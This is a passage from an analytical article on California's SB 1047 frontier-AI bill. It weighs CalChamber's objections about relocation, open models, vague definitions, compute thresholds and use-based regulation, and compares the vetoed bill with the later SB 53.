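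Supporters replied that the bill left smaller open models alone and would help startups in other ways. Wiener told the June hearing that CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, would be "an equalizer" because startups and researchers could use it. He also praised a rule that would make computing prices more transparent, but the legislature dropped it before the final vote. The bill created only a group to design CalCompute, which had to report by January 2026, and even the group depended on money in a future state budget. A working cluster would have helped researchers run experiments, but it could not have replaced an open model that Meta decided not to publish, because nobody proposed to give each startup $100 million of computing. SB 53 revived CalCompute in 2025, again as a plan that needed funding.

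### Would companies have left California?

Starting in March, CalChamber warned that developers would move to other states. In September, it told Newsom that the bill would drive investment to other technology hubs in the US and abroad. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in the firm's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* that most startups would "simply have to relocate".

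None of them estimated how many companies would leave. The closest figure was in CalChamber's veto request, which put the possible loss of future tax revenue in the "tens of millions of dollars". California's general fund takes in more than $200 billion a year, so even a $90 million loss would be less than 0.05 percent of it. That is hard to reconcile with CalChamber's warning of a "potentially devastating" effect.

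Wiener called the threat to relocate a red herring, because a company's duties under the bill would depend on doing business in California, wherever its offices were. OpenAI could not have avoided them by moving to Nevada unless it also gave up its Californian customers. The state's privacy law works the same way, and Wiener told Lofgren that predictions of an exodus over that law had proved false.

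The final text did not contain the rule he described. It applied to any person who trained a covered model and did not mention business in California. Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so developers could avoid the bill by leaving. This was probably too hopeful for companies with Californian customers. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. But that law regulated sales within California, whereas SB 1047's duties began before training, which might happen in Texas. Wiener's answer was weakest for open models, because the bill would have been harder to apply to an out-of-state developer that posted weights online for free and had no Californian customers.

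A company could have withheld its products from California to avoid the bill. Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple and Meta, which had held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Withholding products would have hurt Californian users, but that differs from the loss of companies and jobs that CalChamber predicted.

### What has happened since the veto

SB 53, California's narrower law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. The following month, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion, and OpenAI announced $110 billion in investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Both companies have kept their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google remains in Mountain View. CalChamber had told Newsom that 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Newsom's veto message gave the number as 32, as did his office when he signed SB 53 a year later.

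The most prominent exception is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Texas-based SpaceX bought in February 2026. But when Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX would leave California, he blamed a state law about gender identity in schools, and he publicly supported SB 1047 the following month.

These events count against CalChamber's broad prediction that regulating AI development would drive investment away. They cannot show what SB 1047 would have done, because it never took effect and SB 53 has no shutdown requirement or ban on risky releases. Investors were also putting large sums into AI across the country, and some of that money might have gone to California under almost any law. The enormous investments in Anthropic and OpenAI also don't show how many small startups chose to open somewhere else.

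American companies have continued to release open models, though often not their best ones. In early 2026 Google published Gemma 4 and Nvidia published Nemotron 3 Super. Arcee AI, a small American startup, released a model with 400 billion parameters in January and said its whole family of models had cost about $20 million. But Meta released its flagship model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April, so the change that opponents of SB 1047 had feared most happened without the bill. The bill might still have done harm by leading Meta to close its models sooner or leading other companies to do the same.

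Startups that want open models increasingly use Chinese ones. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all San Francisco companies. The chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended building up American open models.

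The House report supports CalChamber's claim that businesses depend on open models, and it suggests a better argument than the one CalChamber made. If SB 1047 had discouraged American releases, some startups would probably have switched to Chinese models. California could not have regulated those models effectively, because enforcing the bill against a Chinese laboratory with no property in the United States would have been far harder than enforcing it against Meta.

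But useful open models have often cost far less than the bill's $100 million threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, estimated that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million in computing. That excludes earlier research and experiments, but even ten times as much would have been well below the threshold. An American company could have trained and published a model at that cost without taking on any of SB 1047's safety duties.

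## Were the definitions too vague, and should the law have regulated uses instead of models?

CalChamber's fourth argument was that companies could not tell which models SB 1047 covered or what the bill required. CalChamber also thought the state should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone, an objection that better drafting would not have resolved.

### Could developers tell what the bill required?

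The March version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 on "commonly used" benchmarks (standard tests). Wiener added this clause because training was becoming more efficient, so a fixed threshold might soon miss powerful models.

CalChamber's letter of 8 May 2024, *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models*, said there was "little to no certainty" about what the clause meant. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee had already said it was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. One model can beat another at mathematics and lose to it at biology, so careful lawyers could have disagreed about whether the bill applied. By June the clause was gone, and a model had to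 exceed both the computing threshold and the $100 million cost threshold to be covered.

CalChamber was right about this clause, but its success weakened one of its later arguments. In August, it objected that the bill defined covered models by computing power and cost "rather than capability". The clause it had attacked in the spring was the only part of the definition that considered capability. A capability test tracks the danger more closely than a compute or cost threshold, but it is harder to apply. In its May letter, floor alert and veto request, CalChamber criticised both approaches and did not propose a better capability test.

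The catch-22 over proving safety before training ended in a similar way. The bill had never blocked training. Senate staff expected most developers to conclude that they could not make the safety finding and to train under safeguards instead. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption that came with the finding, its staff also argued that the bill assumed models above the threshold were risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. The amendment removed CalChamber's complaint by making the bill stricter. In late August, CalChamber's floor alert listed "the timing of training" among the concerns that amendments had touched on.

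The May letter also criticised several less prominent terms, and most of them changed.

| Wording CalChamber criticised | Final bill |
|---|---|
| A "reasonable margin for safety" when judging whether a model was nearly dangerous | Removed along with the exemption |
| A duty to incorporate "industry best practices" | A duty to consider certain guidance |
| "Unsafe" behaviour by a model as a reportable incident | Behaviour that no user requested, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm |
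| Companies that "operate" a computing cluster | Still undefined |

The last complaint was a good one, because the bill did not specify which company had to check customers' identities when one owned a computing cluster, another ran its software and a third rented part of it.

### Did "critical harm" include phishing?

CalChamber claimed in both the floor alert and the veto request that "critical harm" was broad enough to include "automated phishing campaigns". Phishing means tricking people into handing over money or passwords, usually by email.

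Under the California Legislature's final text, phishing could have counted as a critical harm mainly if it was part of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or if a model committed the fraud with limited human oversight. It also had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. CalChamber mentioned neither condition. If each victim lost $1,000, a single campaign would have needed 500,000 victims to reach $500 million. That amount is more than a sixth of the roughly $2.9 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2023 from business email compromise, a type of fraud that often begins with phishing.

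The claim had some basis, though. The clause on crimes by models did not require the damage to come from a single incident. If thousands of customers had each used a model to run small frauds, the Attorney General might have tried to add up the losses. The June version was narrower, because it counted only serious or violent felonies, and California's lists of those leave out most fraud. Later amendments extended the clause to most crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. In August, CalChamber told legislators that the bill "still" covered phishing, and the amendments had made that reading more plausible.

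CalChamber could have made a stronger complaint about "mass casualties", which the bill never defined, or about the catch-all for other harms of "comparable severity". Even the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, warned that the $500 million damage threshold would be very hard to assess in testing. A test can show that a model finds flaws in power grid software, but not whether an attack would cause $400 million or $600 million in damage. The institute proposed removing the figure, which would have broadened the bill.

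### Was computing power a sensible measure of danger?

CalChamber argued that the bill equated a model's size with its risk, which made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because it would burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

Wiener answered that the threshold only identified which models needed testing. According to the Senate staff, he argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, while its performance on any particular task is harder to predict. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 FLOP. Tests of those models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to test models trained with ten times as much computing power. President Biden's executive order used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

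This is a good answer to the objection that the threshold was too broad. The developer of a large, harmless model would have had to pay for tests, audits and paperwork, but could then have released it.

It does not answer the charge that the threshold was too narrow. The Assembly staff thought it "not unthinkable" that better data and design would one day make a 10^25 FLOP model capable of critical harm, and they noted that the European Union had set its threshold at that level. They also thought 10^26 FLOP models might prove harmless. Their solution was to let a state agency change the computing threshold. But because the agency could not lower the cost threshold, the bill would still not have applied to a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train.

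Small models can already produce dangerous information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers made an AI system for designing drugs search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known agents. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals, which is difficult, but a law based on the size of general-purpose models would not have covered the system.

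### Was the threshold obsolete within a year?

CalChamber predicted in spring 2024 that the 10^26 FLOP threshold would "become obsolete within a year, requiring the law to change yet again". No known model had reached it by then. The first was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, so the threshold was only beginning to matter a year after the prediction. Other leading developers have since passed it, but there is no exact public count because they rarely publish their training figures. The legislature chose 10^26 again when it returned to the subject in September 2025.

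CalChamber's prediction looks more accurate if "obsolete" means that models trained with less computation would become just as capable. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about one-thirtieth of the threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Later that year, the Assembly staff listed R1 and OpenAI's o3 among modern frontier models.

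DeepSeek's V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks 21 months after GPT-4's release, with about a sixth of the computing that outside estimates give for GPT-4, which shows how quickly the computing needed for a given level of ability can fall. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took between 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so if that pace continued, a developer could match Grok 3 by late 2026 with somewhat less than 10^26 FLOP. V3's results do not show that it could match a 10^26 FLOP model, because no such model was public when DeepSeek released V3.

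Criminals could also use cheap open models that the bill did not cover. But SB 1047 was meant to prevent disasters much larger than ordinary cybercrime, and it is less clear that cheap models can cause those.

Even if the threshold was too narrow, that was a reason to add rules for smaller models, and CalChamber was not asking for any.

### Should the law regulate uses instead?

CalChamber's more basic objection was that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". The same model can write a shopping list, screen job applicants or help diagnose cancer, and the danger depends largely on how it is used. Agencies that understand employment or medicine can write rules for those settings that apply to models of any size and address harms people already suffer. In a letter that CalChamber publicised, Congresswoman Lofgren criticised SB 1047 for focusing on hypothetical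 existential risks while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes.

Rules about uses work well for hospitals and employers, which the state can inspect and fine, but badly against someone trying to make a nerve agent, who would not apply for a licence. Making the weapon is already a serious crime, so banning the use of AI to do it would add little. If a model causes harm without anyone's instructions, there may be no user to punish. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once developers have built unsafe systems, the state has no way to enforce limits on the people who use them or on the systems themselves.

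Before release, the developer is also the only company that can test the model, unless it gives someone else access. It can switch off the safeguards and see what the model can do. If the law left testing to users, thousands of businesses would have to test the same model, most without the necessary expertise. For an open model, the tests would also come too late.

American law already restricts who may possess explosives and the deadliest pathogens, because punishing someone after an attack does not undo it. It doesn't restrict who may own a computer, although criminals often use them. Whether the law should treat a frontier model more like a pathogen or more like a computer depends on how much the model helps people do terrible things that they could not do before. SB 1047 would have made developers investigate that question for each covered model, which the law could not require under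 a rule against ever regulating the technology.

California could also regulate both uses and models. SB 1047 left other AI laws in place and put almost no burden on ordinary users of AI. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said businesses that build applications on other companies' models would have "little or no new duties".

CalChamber has also fought many rules about how AI is used, although it wrote in January 2025 that it could support a law that required "certain best practices", banned certain applications or punished bad actors. In 2025 it opposed SB 7, which would have restricted how employers use automated systems to discipline and fire workers. Newsom vetoed the bill. CalChamber later added five AI bills to its "Affordability Agenda", a list of proposals it considers costly, saying they would "overregulate and possibly ban the use of" AI tools by businesses.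 It may have had good reasons to oppose each of these bills, but given its record, it seems unlikely that it would have supported a bill about uses in 2024.

### What did Newsom accept?

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted two of CalChamber's points. He agreed that cost and computing power were poor guides to danger. Smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also agreed that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

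Newsom added that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This was misleading, because a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no new safety duties. The model's developer would have had to test it, because a model that can answer customers' questions can usually do many other things.

Newsom rejected the claims that there was "no problem here to solve" and that California had no role in solving it. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". CalChamber had told him the threats "in no way appear to be imminent" and asked for consistent national rules, but he answered that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

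Newsom's veto message did not mention liability for other people's misuse, open-source models or the shutdown duty, which were the main subjects of CalChamber's campaign. He worried about innovation, but mostly he complained that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He offered no evidence of his own that small models were as dangerous as large ones.

### What did SB 53 keep?

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to study frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group concluded that no single threshold was adequate and that lawmakers should be able to change both the threshold values and what they measure. It also recommended more transparency from developers and a system for reporting incidents.

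Wiener based SB 53 partly on this report. The bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (final version) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP at any cost; most duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
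| Central duty | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
| Shutdown, outside audits, checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of training computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
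| Changes to the threshold | By a state agency | By the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

SB 53 fixed several of the definitions. It replaced "mass casualties" with a number, dropped the catch-all for comparable harms and required the damage to come from one incident, so nobody could add up thousands of small frauds to reach the threshold.

But both objections Newsom had accepted also apply to SB 53. It uses the same computing threshold and makes no distinction between a model used in a hospital and one used in a toy. Because SB 53 requires much less of developers, wrongly including a harmless model matters less. The developer only has to publish documents, whereas under SB 1047 it could have faced a ban on release. But missing a dangerous small model is as serious a problem under SB 53 as it was under SB 1047.

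CalChamber's position was "oppose unless amended", meaning it would drop its opposition if the legislature made certain changes. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CalChamber and two technology trade groups welcomed recent amendments but objected to the focus on large companies. They wrote that small companies could build dangerous models too, "as demonstrated by the Chinese company DeepSeek". Newsom's experts had used the same example to warn against thresholds based on company size.

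Removing the revenue test, as CalChamber wanted, would not have brought DeepSeek's V3 under SB 53, because the model was trained with too little computing power to be covered. The letter also implied that smaller companies were exempt, but any company that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP had to report serious incidents and publish basic information. CalChamber was now complaining that a bill went too easy on small developers, after warning in 2024 that regulation would hurt startups.

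The letter's other objections were narrower:

- SB 53 should make clear that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.
- Reports to the state might expose trade secrets or help hackers.
- Existing whistleblower law was sufficient.
- Companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

CalChamber also objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", but that was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. CalChamber argued that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, but the bill already let companies amend their reports later.

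Anthropic supported SB 53, contrasting its disclosure rules with SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates" and arguing that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. SB 53 was also fairly close to what CalChamber had said in January it could support, since the bill mostly required companies to follow and publish their own safety practices.

The Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. It may propose a different computing threshold, or criteria based on what models can do. If it proposes such criteria, it will have to say who decides which benchmarks count, a question Senate staff raised in 2024.
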